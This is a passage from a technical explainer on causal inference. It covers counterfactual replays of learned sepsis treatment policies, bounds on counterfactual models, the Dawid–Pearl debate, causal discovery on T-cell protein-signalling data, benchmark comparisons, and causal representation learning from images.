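| Learned policy, estimated by reweighting the records | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Learned policy, estimated by simulating the learned MDP | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Learned policy, true result | −0.27 | −0.19 |

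Both estimates favoured the learned policy, which did much worse than the physicians. The reweighting estimate, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the learned policy would have chosen, was also very unstable, ranging from −0.42 to 0.99 in 95% of the runs with deleted variables. The deleted variables explain only part of the failure, because the policy also did badly when no variables were deleted. In that case there are 1,440 possible states, and 1,000 patients is a small sample to learn from.

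### Replaying a patient's stay

The learned MDP gives the probability of each next state, but a replay needs an equation that says which state follows for a given value of the noise. Many equations fit the same probabilities. Oberst and Sontag illustrate this with four outcomes, which we can label as a patient's condition after one step:

| | Worse | Unchanged | Slightly better | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
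| Treatment given | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose the patient's condition stayed unchanged. One possible equation divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices as wide as these probabilities, in the order of the table, and the outcome is the slice that contains a randomly drawn point. Since the outcome was "unchanged", the point fell between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative treatment, the "slightly better" slice covers that range, so the patient would have improved slightly. If we swap the last two slices, the "recovered" slice covers it instead, so the patient would have recovered. The two orderings give identical results in every experiment.

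The first answer is odd, because the alternative treatment makes a slight improvement less likely than before and leaves "unchanged" exactly as likely. Oberst and Sontag rule such answers out with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Let outcome i be the one that occurred, with probability p_i under the actual treatment and p′_i under the alternative. The outcome could have been j instead only if

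p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i

In words, switching treatments must raise the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. For the patient above, this leaves only "unchanged" and "recovered" as possible outcomes. When there are two outcomes, the condition implies monotonicity, so it also selects model A over model B.

Oberst and Sontag's equation, the Gumbel-max model, satisfies the condition. To replay one time step, they set up this equation and then carry out abduction, action and prediction.

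1. **Write the outcome as a contest.** For each possible next state i, draw a random number u_i between 0 and 1 and turn it into noise, g_i = −log(−log u_i), which follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. Add it to log p_i. The state with the highest total is the one that occurs. Likelier states start with a higher score, and the shape of the noise ensures that state i wins with probability exactly p_i.
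2. **Infer the noise from the record (abduction).** The record shows which state won, so the noise must have given that state the highest total. The simplest method is to draw sets of noise and throw away those in which another state wins. A faster one first draws the winning total, whose distribution is the same whichever state wins. It then draws the other totals from Gumbel distributions cut off at that height, and subtracts log p_i from each total to recover the noise.
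3. **Run the contest again (action and prediction).** Keep the noise, replace each log p_i by log p′_i, and see which state now has the highest total.

To prove stability, suppose i beat j in the record but j beats i in the replay. Then log p_i + g_i > log p_j + g_j and log p′_i + g_i < log p′_j + g_j. Subtracting the first inequality from the second cancels the noise and leaves the stability condition. For the patient in the table, the Gumbel-max model gives a 77% chance of remaining unchanged under the alternative treatment and a 23% chance of recovering.

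Repeating this at every time step replays a whole stay. As long as the new policy chooses the same treatments as the physicians, the replay matches the record exactly, because the same probabilities and noise produce the same winner. Once the treatments differ, the replay may enter states the patient was never in. It then uses the probabilities for those states, still with the noise from the record.

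### What the replays revealed

Oberst and Sontag replayed each of the 1,000 stays five times under the learned policy and took the most common ending. Averaged over all patients, the replays were about as optimistic as simulating the learned MDP. This is unsurprising because, if the records fit an MDP, averaging the replays gives that MDP's forecast, whichever equation one picks for the noise. The replays add a breakdown of the forecast by patient.

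Oberst and Sontag sorted the patients by their actual outcome (death, discharge or neither) and their outcome in the replays. In 10% of cases, a patient who had died would most likely have gone home, according to the replays. A doctor can check such a prediction against the patient's chart. They did this for one patient, whose five replays all ended in discharge. The full chart, including glucose readings that the computer did not have, showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

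The cause was easy to trace. Discharge requires four normal signs, but the computer had data on only three, with glucose missing. Because dangerous glucose levels were fairly rare, it had learned that stopping treatment when the other three were normal usually led to discharge.

The replays were useful here even though they were wrong. They picked out a small set of charts and showed where in each chart to look, and a reviewer could then find the problem in the glucose readings. This is a reasonable way to debug a policy, but it only works if the reviewer has information that the model lacks. There is also little evidence that it works, since Oberst and Sontag planted the flaw and knew what to look for. No physicians took part, so the study does not measure how often a reviewer would have caught the problem.

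The Gumbel-max model could not have inferred the missing variable from the record. It treats the noise at each step as independent of the noise at every other step, but diabetes lasts the whole stay. The model therefore cannot use repeated swings in a patient's condition to predict how that patient would respond later.

### One model among many

Researchers have widely used the Gumbel-max model to explain the decisions of learned policies, and have applied similar counterfactual inference to language models, which also choose each word from a list of probabilities. But the data don't determine the choice of the Gumbel-max model. Oberst and Sontag acknowledged this, and said they knew of no other model that satisfied stability and could reproduce any set of probabilities. They left open whether another such model existed, and how much the replays would change under a different choice.

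Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, compute the highest and lowest probability that any compatible SCM could give. They use a general form of SCM in which each noise value is a table listing the next state for every combination of state and action. Even three states and two actions give 3⁶ = 729 possible tables. Each SCM is a probability distribution over these tables, and the bounds come from searching all the distributions that reproduce the MDP. This search is far too large for realistic problems, but Lally and colleagues proved that the bounds reduce to short formulas.

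Without further assumptions the bounds are often useless, running from 0 to 1. They therefore require stability and add a second condition, which they also call monotonicity although it differs from the one above. Seeing an outcome must not make it less likely in the counterfactual, and failing to see an outcome that was possible must not make it more likely. Applied to the patient whose condition stayed unchanged, the various assumptions give these chances under the alternative treatment:

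| Assumption | Unchanged | Slightly better | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices in the first order | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Slices in the second order | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gumbel-max | 77% | 0% | 23% |
| Stability alone | 0–100% | 0% | 0–100% |
| Stability and the second condition | 50–100% | 0% | 0–50% |

So we can infer almost nothing from stability alone about whether this patient would have recovered. The Gumbel-max model's 23% comes mostly from the shape of its noise distribution, and nobody has offered a medical reason for choosing that shape.

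The second condition can also be disputed. In a toy example from the same paper, the Gumbel-max model raises the probability of a state from its normal 0.6 to 0.65, although that state could have occurred in the record and did not. Lally and colleagues consider this implausible, and their two conditions fix the value at 0.6. Their bounds therefore exclude the Gumbel-max model in this case, and "all compatible models" means all those that meet both conditions. Analysts who doubt either condition can drop it. In the sepsis environment that Lally and colleagues tested, dropping both increased the average width of the bounds only from 0.138 to 0.140.

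The bounds also lead to different advice. Lally and colleagues looked for a cautious policy, the one with the best result under the least favourable model within the bounds, and compared it with the policy that looks best under Gumbel-max. In the sepsis environment, the average worst-case value was 1,660 for the cautious policy and −85 for the Gumbel-max policy, on a reward scale running into the thousands. The cautious policy was bound to score higher because it maximises worst-case value, but the size of the gap shows how much can depend on the choice of equation. When they instead averaged over models within the bounds, the Gumbel-max policy did better than the cautious one on a sepsis record that had ended in catastrophe, though neither reliably improved on what had happened.

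In practice analysts must also estimate the MDP's probabilities from a limited number of records. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, widen the bounds to allow for this. In a small navigation task, they used one policy's records to bound how well a better policy would do, and averaged the bounds over 100 records. The true value was 333. With 10,000 paths to learn from, the bounds were 183 and 398, and with a million they were 241 and 389. Even with perfect knowledge of the MDP they would be 249 and 387, and no amount of data on this system could narrow them further.

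They also ask how few actions would have had to change to guarantee a better result. On one path that ended in a fire, changing one action was enough to avoid the fire on most replays, but reaching the goal required changing two. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated this number, which matters if the aim is to find which decisions were to blame.

None of these bounds would have revealed the error in the sepsis ward, because they assume that the state includes everything relevant. They cover every equation that fits the MDP and, in the later paper, every MDP that fits the records, but with glucose missing from the state, all of these models could be wrong in the same way.

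### Dawid's objection and Pearl's reply

The statistician Philip Dawid would rather avoid such questions. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) argues that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome, and that conclusions may depend on assumptions about it that nobody can check. He considers counterfactuals "unnecessary and potentially misleading" for predicting the effects of an action. He prefers ordinary decision theory, which compares the probable consequences of the available actions. Dawid (2014) adds that this approach needs only a small extension of standard statistics, without potential responses or deterministic equations.

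The coin illustrates the worry. Dawid holds that models which no observation can tell apart should lead to the same inferences, but models A and B imply different shares of patients saved by the treatment. The objection also has some force in the sepsis ward, because a hospital choosing between the two policies only needs to know which one gives better results on average, and that doesn't require counterfactuals.

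Pearl's reply centers on two questions from Dawid: "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?" and "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" According to Pearl, Dawid considers the second question important but untestable. Pearl argues that it can't be both, because if the answer matters, it must affect some future decision, and the results of that decision will test it. He interprets the second question as being about how likely aspirin is to help with the next headache, given that the last one went away after the person took aspirin. An experimenter can find out by following the same people through several headaches.

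Pearl also argues that comparing a trial with passive records can refute some counterfactual assumptions. In the trial of the hypertension drug, 40% of patients survive without it. In the records, untreated survivors make up only 22.7% of all patients, so to reach 40%, another 17.3% must be treated patients who would have survived without the drug. But treated survivors make up 21.5% of all patients, so the drug must have saved at least 4.2%. This refutes the assumption that the drug never saves anyone, which neither dataset could have done alone.

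Pearl's test with repeated headaches is less general than he makes it sound. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a headache goes away. If each person keeps the same result for life, giving them aspirin for one headache and nothing for the next will distinguish model A from model B. If the coin is tossed again for every headache, both models predict the same results however long the experiment lasts. Pearl says that the test assumes people's characteristics do not change, and that this assumption is also testable in principle. But a patient who has died of sepsis cannot go through it again, and the Gumbel-max model draws new noise at every step.

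The second kind of question still arises, even though it is hard to test. Oberst and Sontag point out that a malpractice claim requires showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach in care. Pearl compares a language in which one cannot ask this to banning division to prevent division by zero. The bounds are a fair compromise, since they answer the question as far as the data and the stated assumptions allow.

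### Assumptions that reach across worlds

An assumption is "cross-world" if it relates what would happen to someone under one condition to what would happen to the same person under another. Wang and colleagues compare how much the main frameworks for causal inference rely on such assumptions.

| Framework | What it describes | Cross-world assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph with the do-operator | The distribution of outcomes under each intervention | None, but it cannot express the share saved |
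| Potential outcomes | Each person's outcome under each treatment, of which we observe one | None needed for average effects |
| Single-world intervention graph | Potential outcomes under one intervention at a time | None |
| SCM with independent noise | Every variable as a function of its causes and noise | Many |

A single-world intervention graph splits the treatment variable into two parts. One part keeps the incoming arrows and represents the treatment the person would naturally have received, while the other carries the imposed treatment's effect to the outcome. The graph can therefore relate natural choices to outcomes under an imposed treatment, but it never contains the same person's outcomes under two different treatments. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (Habib, Belle and He, 2026) adapts the idea to a probabilistic logic programming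 language and cuts inference time by about 35% compared with a method that duplicates the whole model.

Independent noise is a strong assumption, although statisticians make similar ones in ordinary regressions. Wang and colleagues count the free probabilities in a model with a covariate L, a treatment A and an outcome Y, each either 0 or 1. A full description of a person includes the value of L, the treatment they would receive for each value of L, and the outcome they would have for each of the four combinations of L and A. The joint distribution of these seven binary quantities has 2⁷ − 1 = 127 free probabilities. Assuming that nothing unmeasured confounds A and Y, which is enough to estimate the average effect, reduces the number to 123. Independent noise reduces it to 1 + 3 + 15 = 19.

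Most of the 104 additional constraints are cross-world, and a randomised trial cannot test them. One requires that the treatment a person would receive if L were 1 be independent of how that person would fare if L were 0.

In return, analysts can answer some questions that a causal graph alone leaves open. An example is the natural direct effect, which compares a patient's outcome without treatment to the outcome with treatment when an intermediate variable, such as blood pressure, stays at its untreated level. If the noise terms are independent, analysts can identify this effect from data on treatment, blood pressure and outcome. Yang and Bareinboim show that an experiment could also measure it by feeding one treatment value to the mechanism for blood pressure and another to the mechanism for the outcome, but few real treatments can be divided this way.

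Even the assumption of independent noise is not enough to determine what share of patients a treatment saves. Models A and B both satisfy this assumption when a trial assigns the treatment, but the share is 0 in A and 0.5 in B. To get a single figure, an analyst must also restrict the equations, as monotonicity and the Gumbel-max model do.

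## Learning the graph from measurements: a protein network in immune cells

In the drug example, the Chicago study and the sepsis ward, somebody supplied the graph, but often nobody knows enough to do that. A biologist may be able to measure a dozen molecules in a cell without knowing which of them act on which. Causal discovery is the attempt to infer the graph from data on such variables. It can succeed only to the extent that different graphs predict different data.

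### Graphs with the same independences

Raf, Mek and Erk are proteins that pass signals inside human cells. Biologists believe that Raf activates Mek, which in turn activates Erk. Suppose we did not know this and could only measure how active each protein is in many cells. If Mek is in the middle, two arrows can form four different graphs, for which d-separation implies the following:

| Graph | Raf and Erk | Raf and Erk once we know Mek | What changes if someone manipulates Mek |
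|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: Raf → Mek → Erk | dependent | independent | Erk |
| Reversed chain: Raf ← Mek ← Erk | dependent | independent | Raf |
| Fork: Raf ← Mek → Erk | dependent | independent | Raf and Erk |
| Collider: Raf → Mek ← Erk | independent | dependent | neither |

Only the collider has its own pattern of independence. The chain, the fork and the reversed chain share a pattern, and they also allow exactly the same distributions. The chain's distribution is P(r) P(m | r) P(e | m). Since P(r) P(m | r) equals P(m) P(r | m), this is the same as P(m) P(r | m) P(e | m), which is the fork's distribution. The same reasoning applies to the reversed chain. Measuring more cells would therefore not distinguish these three graphs, even though blocking Raf affects Erk only in the chain. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, shows that in the linear case, if the two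 links have strengths b and c, the effect of the first variable on the last is bc in the chain and zero in the fork and the reversed chain.

Inferring a graph from independences requires two assumptions. The Markov assumption is that every variable is independent of its non-effects once we know its direct causes. It holds in any SCM that has no loops and has independent noise terms. Faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies.

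Faithfulness fails when effects cancel. Suppose each unit of X raises Y by 6 directly but also raises Z by 2, and each unit of Z lowers Y by 3. X and Y are then independent, and an algorithm that assumes faithfulness will omit the arrow between them. A thermostat produces something close to exact cancellation by design, and in a finite sample a near-cancellation can look the same as an exact one.

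A Markov equivalence class is the set of all graphs that imply the same independences. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs without loops or hidden common causes are in the same class exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose outer variables have no arrow between them. Under the two assumptions, we can therefore use independences in passive data to learn which variables to connect, but often the directions of only some arrows.

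### Testing for independence

The PC algorithm, which takes its name from its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, recovers the class by testing for independence.

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. For each pair, look for a set of neighbouring variables that makes the two independent. Try the empty set, then single neighbours, then pairs, and so on. If a set works, erase the line and record the set.
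3. Wherever A and C each have a line to B but none to each other, look up the set that separated them. If B is not in it, B must be a collider, so draw A → B ← C.
4. Direct any remaining line if the opposite direction would create a new collider or a loop.

For the chain Raf → Mek → Erk, step 2 erases the line between Raf and Erk after a test that holds Mek fixed. Mek is in the recorded set, so it is not a collider, and the algorithm leaves the other two lines undirected.

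PC assumes that no two variables share a hidden cause. Each step also relies on earlier tests, and Triantafillou, Lagani and colleagues (2017) warn in *Predicting Causal Relationships from Biological Data* that one mistaken test can affect seemingly remote parts of the graph.

### Scoring whole graphs

Greedy equivalence search (GES) compares graphs by a score, typically the log-likelihood of the data under the best-fitting equations minus a penalty for each parameter. An extra arrow therefore raises the score only if it improves the fit by more than the added penalty. Mooij and Heskes (2013), in *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data*, put the number of loop-free graphs on 11 variables at about 3.1 × 10²², which is too many to score them all.

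GES starts with a graph that has no arrows, repeatedly adds the arrow that raises the score most, and then removes arrows for as long as doing so raises the score. It moves between equivalence classes because the usual scores are equal for all graphs in a class. With enough data and suitable assumptions, it reaches the right class, but it cannot identify which graph in that class is correct.

### Restricting the equations

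Analysts can determine the direction of the remaining lines if they make an assumption about the equations. Assuming independent noise is not enough, because any joint distribution of X and Y fits some SCM in which X causes Y and another in which Y causes X (Qiao, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *CDFM*).

LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, assumes linear equations and independent noise that does not follow a bell curve. An example with two coin flips shows how these assumptions let us infer the direction of causation. Let X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y ← X + N, where N is a second, independent flip with the same values. If we regress Y on X, the residual is N, which is independent of X. If we regress X on Y, the best line is X = Y/2 and the residual is (X − N)/2, which is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but 1 or −1 when Y is 0. This residual is uncorrelated with Y, as least squares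 guarantees, but its size depends on Y. We can therefore reject the backward model, because it violates the assumption of independent noise.

If X and N followed bell curves, the residuals would be independent in both directions and the method could not identify the causal direction. With more than two variables, one version of LiNGAM searches for a variable that is independent of the residuals left by regressing each of the others on it. It places that variable first, subtracts its influence from the others and repeats the search.

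Additive-noise models allow curved relationships, Y ← f(X) + N, and use the same comparison of residuals. Curvature can reveal the causal direction even when the noise is Gaussian. Qiao and colleagues tested this with a neural network they had fine-tuned for the task, using data from y = x + bx³ + noise. With b = 0 and Gaussian noise, the network classified the direction correctly about half the time, as the theory predicts. When |b| was at least 0.1, accuracy was 97% or more.

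### What interventions add

Manipulating Mek would distinguish all four graphs in the table. Manipulating Raf would not distinguish the fork from the reversed chain, because Mek and Erk would stay the same under both.

GIES, which Alain Hauser and Peter Bühlmann published in 2012, extends GES to experimental data. For cells in which an experimenter has set Mek, the score leaves out Mek's equation and keeps the others, which again assumes modularity. Gao, Reuter and colleagues explain in *CIDER-FM* (2026) that experiments help because removing the arrows into the target can expose differences between graphs that predict the same passive data. When it does, the equivalence class splits into smaller ones.

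An intervention can be informative even if it does not set any measured variable to a chosen value. Triantafillou and colleagues describe natural killer cells treated with PMA, a chemical that raises the activity of the proteins Erk and Zap70. Among cells with the same Erk activity, Zap70 activity does not depend on whether the cell received PMA. The experimenters decided which cells to treat, so no protein can have caused the treatment. Given faithfulness, the remaining explanation is that Erk acts on Zap70.

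### Eleven molecules in a T cell

Sachs, Perez and colleagues (2005), in *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, applied a score-based search to signalling in human T cells. They measured nine proteins and two lipids in each cell by flow cytometry, which uses fluorescent antibodies to take readings from thousands of cells one at a time. Two of the nine experimental conditions stimulated the cells in general, and each of the other seven used a chemical that activates or inhibits a particular part of the network.

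The analysis used 5,400 cells. A program searched for a simple graph that fit the data well, changing one arrow at a time. Sachs and colleagues collected 500 high-scoring graphs, rather than only the best one, and kept the arrows that appeared in at least 85% of them.

This left 17 arrows. Fourteen agreed with well-established links, and one connected the right molecules but pointed the wrong way. Sachs and colleagues found earlier reports of the other two, one in rat heart cells and one in colon cancer cells. The search missed three established links, probably because signalling networks contain feedback loops, which these graphs cannot represent. It recovered Raf → Mek → Erk, although none of the chemicals targeted Raf. It also correctly drew no arrow from Raf to Erk, since Mek accounts for their correlation.

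One of the less established arrows ran from Erk to another protein, Akt. The graph also implied that Erk has no effect on PKA, although the two are correlated. Sachs and colleagues tested both predictions by suppressing one form of Erk, Erk1, with small RNA molecules. Akt activity fell (p = 0.00009), while PKA showed no significant change (p = 0.28). Suppressing the other form, Erk2, did not affect Akt. These results are stronger evidence for the graph than its agreement with the literature, because the experiment could have contradicted it. However, the experiment tested only two of the graph's many predictions.

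The team also repeated the analysis with 1,200 cells from conditions without specific interventions. This produced ten lines without directions, eight of which matched established or previously reported links. When the team used only 420 cells drawn from the full dataset, accuracy declined by 11 arrows.

### Doubts about the reference network

The study became a standard test for new algorithms. Researchers score the algorithms against the network that biologists had pieced together over two decades, but they do not all use the same version. Mooij and Heskes count 18 arrows, while *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* uses a graph with 20. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) suggests that versions differ because the biologists' network contains a loop, which most algorithms rule out in advance.

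The data also conflict with the network in places. Mooij and Heskes found no visible dependence between Mek and Erk, even though Mek supposedly activates Erk. If the network is right, this violates faithfulness. Inhibiting Mek also strongly changed Raf, which should be upstream of Mek. Feedback could explain this, or the inhibitor may affect several molecules at once. When Mooij and Heskes ruled out loops, their method drew the arrow from Mek to Raf, the reverse of the textbook direction.

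Another problem is that most of the chemicals changed how strongly a molecule acts on others, rather than setting its level as a do-operation would. This altered the equations for the molecules it acts on. Sachs and colleagues handled this by overwriting the target's measured value with "low" or "high", while Mooij and Heskes let the equations for the molecules affected by the target change. This modelling choice may explain why researchers disagree about how useful the intervention data are. *Reconstructing Causal Biological Networks through Active Learning*, for example, found that including them did not improve accuracy.

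Mooij and Heskes also found that 848 measurements of Raf and Mek were identical in two conditions, apparently because of an error in the published file. Under their scoring, the reference network fitted the data worse than the 2005 graph, which fitted worse than their own. Their graph was chosen for its fit, so its better score doesn't prove it correct. But the result does mean that an algorithm could score worse against the reference network because it described these cells more accurately.

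*Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) compared several methods on the same data and found consistent patterns but also considerable differences. The comparison could not show which method was most reliable, because biologists know only part of the true network. Triantafillou and colleagues analyzed a larger collection of immune-cell data and found results that were consistent across cell types and donors, but the results of different methods often conflicted with each other and with known pathways. A method can make the same mistake on every dataset, so repeatability is weak evidence that an arrow is right.

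### An artefact of simulated data

Trustworthy real graphs are scarce, so researchers test most methods on randomly generated SCMs. They then know the true graph for certain, but the simulation can leave unintended clues to it in the data.

In a chain X → Y → W where both links have strength 1 and every noise term has variance 1, the variances of X, Y and W are 1, 2 and 3, because each variable adds its own noise to the variation of the one before it. Sorting the variables by variance therefore recovers the causal order. Ni explains that this is a legitimate way to identify a graph if the noise variances are equal. But the result depends on units. Recording X in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies its variance by 100 and moves it to the end of the order, although the causes are the same.

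In 2021 Alexander Reisach and colleagues showed that variance tended to increase along the causal order in commonly used simulations, and that several prominent methods owed much of their success to this pattern. A simple baseline that sorted the variables by variance and then ran regressions did about as well. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled every variable to the same variance, the methods no longer recovered the graph. In real datasets the variances depend on the units the instruments use, so there is no reason to expect the same pattern.

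### Where methods stand in 2026

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, compared 18 methods on 1,200 SCMs. A thousand of these were random, 100 described everyday processes such as a household's response to wildfire smoke, and 100 contained scientific formulas. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct (precision) with the share of true arrows found (recall). A perfect graph scores 1. With 1,000 rows of passive data, the average scores included:

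| Method | Random | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Regression in random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

CDFM, TabCausal and FoundCause are neural networks pretrained on many simulated SCMs to predict a graph directly from a new dataset. The last row is a control that ignores causal order. LiNGAM has nearly the same F1 as the control, but the control produces far more wrong arrows. Replacing 200 of the 1,000 rows with interventional data raised GIES's score from 0.47 to 0.52 on the scientific formulas but made no difference on the random SCMs.

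The ranking changed on 13 real datasets, which included the T-cell data. FoundCause fell to 0.21, while CDFM led with 0.39 and TabCausal followed with 0.34. On the seven datasets with interventions, TabCausal reached 0.46 when it could use the interventional data. Li and colleagues caution that experts specified many of the real graphs and nobody has independently verified them, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the experts' graphs.

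Li and colleagues also developed TabCausal, which may have affected their results. In their benchmark, TabCausal beats CDFM by 0.50 to 0.42 on random SCMs with 1,000 rows. In the benchmark by CDFM's developers, Qiao and colleagues, CDFM wins by 0.58 to 0.40. A pretrained model may do well on a simulation because the simulated data resemble its training data, and each team knows its own simulator best.

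Tests on physical systems are more convincing. Qiao and colleagues applied CDFM to passive data from a light tunnel, an apparatus whose causal links its builders could check by experiment. CDFM scored 0.73, which corresponds to finding 24 of the 39 true arrows and predicting 3 false ones. PC scored 0.28. On 95 real pairs of variables with a known causal direction, such as altitude and temperature, CDFM chose the right direction 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

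Biologists can now produce much larger interventional datasets than the one from 2005 by disabling one gene at a time and measuring the activity of many others in single cells. Nobody knows the full graph for these cells, but a benchmark can test a predicted arrow by checking whether disabling the gene at its start changes the activity of the gene at its end. A change shows that the first gene affects the second, though the effect may pass through a third gene.

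### How large a graph people can read

The 11 variables in the T-cell data form 55 pairs, most of which were correlated. Sachs and colleagues credit the small number of arrows with making their graph accurate and interpretable. Because the graph has only 17 arrows, they could list a plausible biochemical route for each one and discuss the exceptions individually.

There is no established limit on how many variables a readable graph can have. Li and colleagues intended people to be able to audit the everyday scenarios in CausalArena, which have 17 to 25 variables and 25 to 67 arrows, with a written reason for every arrow. It seems plausible that a person could review a graph of this size in full, but Li and colleagues did not test how well readers can do so.

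Accuracy may be the tighter constraint. On random SCMs, FoundCause's score fell from 0.67 with 10 variables to 0.56 with 100, and TabCausal's fell from 0.56 to 0.36. If precision and recall are both 0.56, a graph with 200 arrows contains 88 wrong ones, and a reader cannot tell which they are. A reader who doubts an arrow from PC can look up the independence tests behind it, but an arrow from a pretrained model comes from a neural network's internal calculations, which the reader cannot follow.

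A large graph can still be useful if each question involves only a small part of it. To predict what suppressing Erk would do, Sachs and colleagues had to follow only the one arrow leading out of Erk.

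## Finding the causal variables in camera images: the light tunnel test

Sachs and colleagues could search for causal arrows because their instrument measured eleven named molecules, whereas a camera records only pixel brightness. If someone dims a red lamp, thousands of pixels change together, but no pixel causes another to change, and painting over a pixel in the photograph doesn't affect the lamp. An SCM of the scene needs variables such as the lamp's brightness, which the image file doesn't record directly.

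Causal representation learning is the attempt to infer such variables, and the graph that connects them, from raw data. In the usual setup, an SCM generates hidden variables Z = (Z1, …, Zn), and an unknown mixing function g turns them into an observation, X = g(Z). The learner receives only X. Causal discovery on measured variables is the special case in which g leaves the variables as they are.

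A model can predict images well without finding these variables. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a video of a moving person, where the position of one joint constrains the position of another in the same frame. A network may predict the next frame accurately from numbers that each mix information about several joints, but nobody could then use one of those numbers to work out what would happen if a single joint moved.

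### What counts as recovery

Images cannot reveal whether the red lamp should be variable 1 or variable 2, or whether to measure its brightness in watts or as a percentage. The usual definition of success therefore ignores order and scale. As Li, Sun and colleagues state it, a method recovers the hidden variables if each learned variable Ẑ satisfies

Ẑ_j = ψ_j(Z_π(j))

where π is a reordering and each ψ_j is an invertible function of one variable. Each learned number then depends on exactly one true variable and determines its value.

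A weaker standard is to recover variables in blocks. A block of learned numbers must contain all the information about a group of true variables and no other information, but it may mix the members of the group. A network that outputs "red plus blue" and "red minus blue" has recovered the lamp colours as a block but not individually.

### Why passive images are not enough

Suppose a red and a blue lamp vary independently, and let Z1 and Z2 be their brightness relative to the average. If both follow a bell curve with variance 1, then so do

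W1 = (Z1 + Z2)/√2 and W2 = (Z1 − Z2)/√2

and these are also independent of each other. Now imagine a second world in which W1 and W2 are the true causes, and the mixing function converts them back into Z1 and Z2 before producing the image. Both worlds produce every image with the same probability. But raising W1 by one unit brightens both lamps by 0.71, while raising Z1 brightens only the red one.

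LiNGAM avoids a similar ambiguity by assuming that the noise does not follow a bell curve. That assumption doesn't help here, because the mixing function can take any form. We can transform each variable so that it follows a bell curve, rotate the pair as above, and then reverse the first transformation. The new variables are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, and an unrestricted mixing function can undo all three steps.

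Nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA) is the task of separating independent sources after an unknown nonlinear mixing. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that it has no unique solution without further assumptions. Francesco Locatello and colleagues applied this result to machine learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). For any two or more independent hidden variables with a probability density, infinitely many models whose variables are blends of the original ones give the same distribution of images. A method that recovers the right variables in one of these models must get them wrong in another, however many images it is given.

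The theorem covers only independent variables, but the longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), predicts a similar result for dependent ones. Allowing causal links between variables is unlikely to make the task easier. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, point out that nonlinear ICA is the special case of causal representation learning in which the graph has no arrows.

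The result also concerns arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that leads an algorithm to favour the true variables over the blended ones. This could well happen, but the images alone would not be enough to confirm it.

### What interventions add

Suppose an experimenter intervenes on the red lamp so that its variance rises from 1 to 4, and takes more photographs. In the first world, one mechanism has changed. In the second, W1 and W2 now each have variance 2.5, and their correlation has risen from 0 to 0.6. No change to a single mechanism could produce this. If we know the experimenter changed only one mechanism, we can reject the second world.

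Most positive theorems use this idea. They assume data from several environments, each a dataset collected under one setting, such as a particular intervention. In 2023 Chandler Squires and colleagues proved that when the SCM and the mixing function are both linear, one perfect intervention per hidden variable is enough to recover the variables and the graph. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its causes.

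A soft intervention is a weaker kind that changes a variable's equation without removing the influence of its causes, as when a drug lowers the activity of a gene that other genes still regulate. According to Ng and colleagues' comparison of the theorems, soft interventions in the linear setting reveal only which variables are upstream of which, and each learned variable may still be mixed with the variables upstream of it.

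Researchers have since relaxed these conditions, but always with other requirements or limits. Simon Buchholz and colleagues allow nonlinear mixing functions, but they require a linear SCM with Gaussian noise and an intervention on every hidden variable. Ng and colleagues allow soft interventions that hit several unknown variables at once, but they need many environments that differ enough from one another. Under their assumptions, even two hidden variables joined by a single arrow require eight environments. Their theorem guarantees recovery of the whole graph, but a recovered variable may still be mixed with some of its parents.

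If each intervention targets only one variable, the number of environments has to grow in proportion to the number of hidden variables. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) needs fewer environments because it lets each intervention hold several variables constant. It requires that for any two variables, some environment targets the first but not the second, and another targets the second but not the first. Six interventions can satisfy this for 20 variables, because each variable can be targeted by a different set of three interventions, and there are 20 such sets. The experimenter doesn't need to know which variables each intervention targets, but the SCM and mixing function must be linear, and the data must include two different noise levels.

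They also bound the error that comes from having a finite dataset, which most of the theory does not account for. The only earlier bound they know of shrinks in proportion to one over the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

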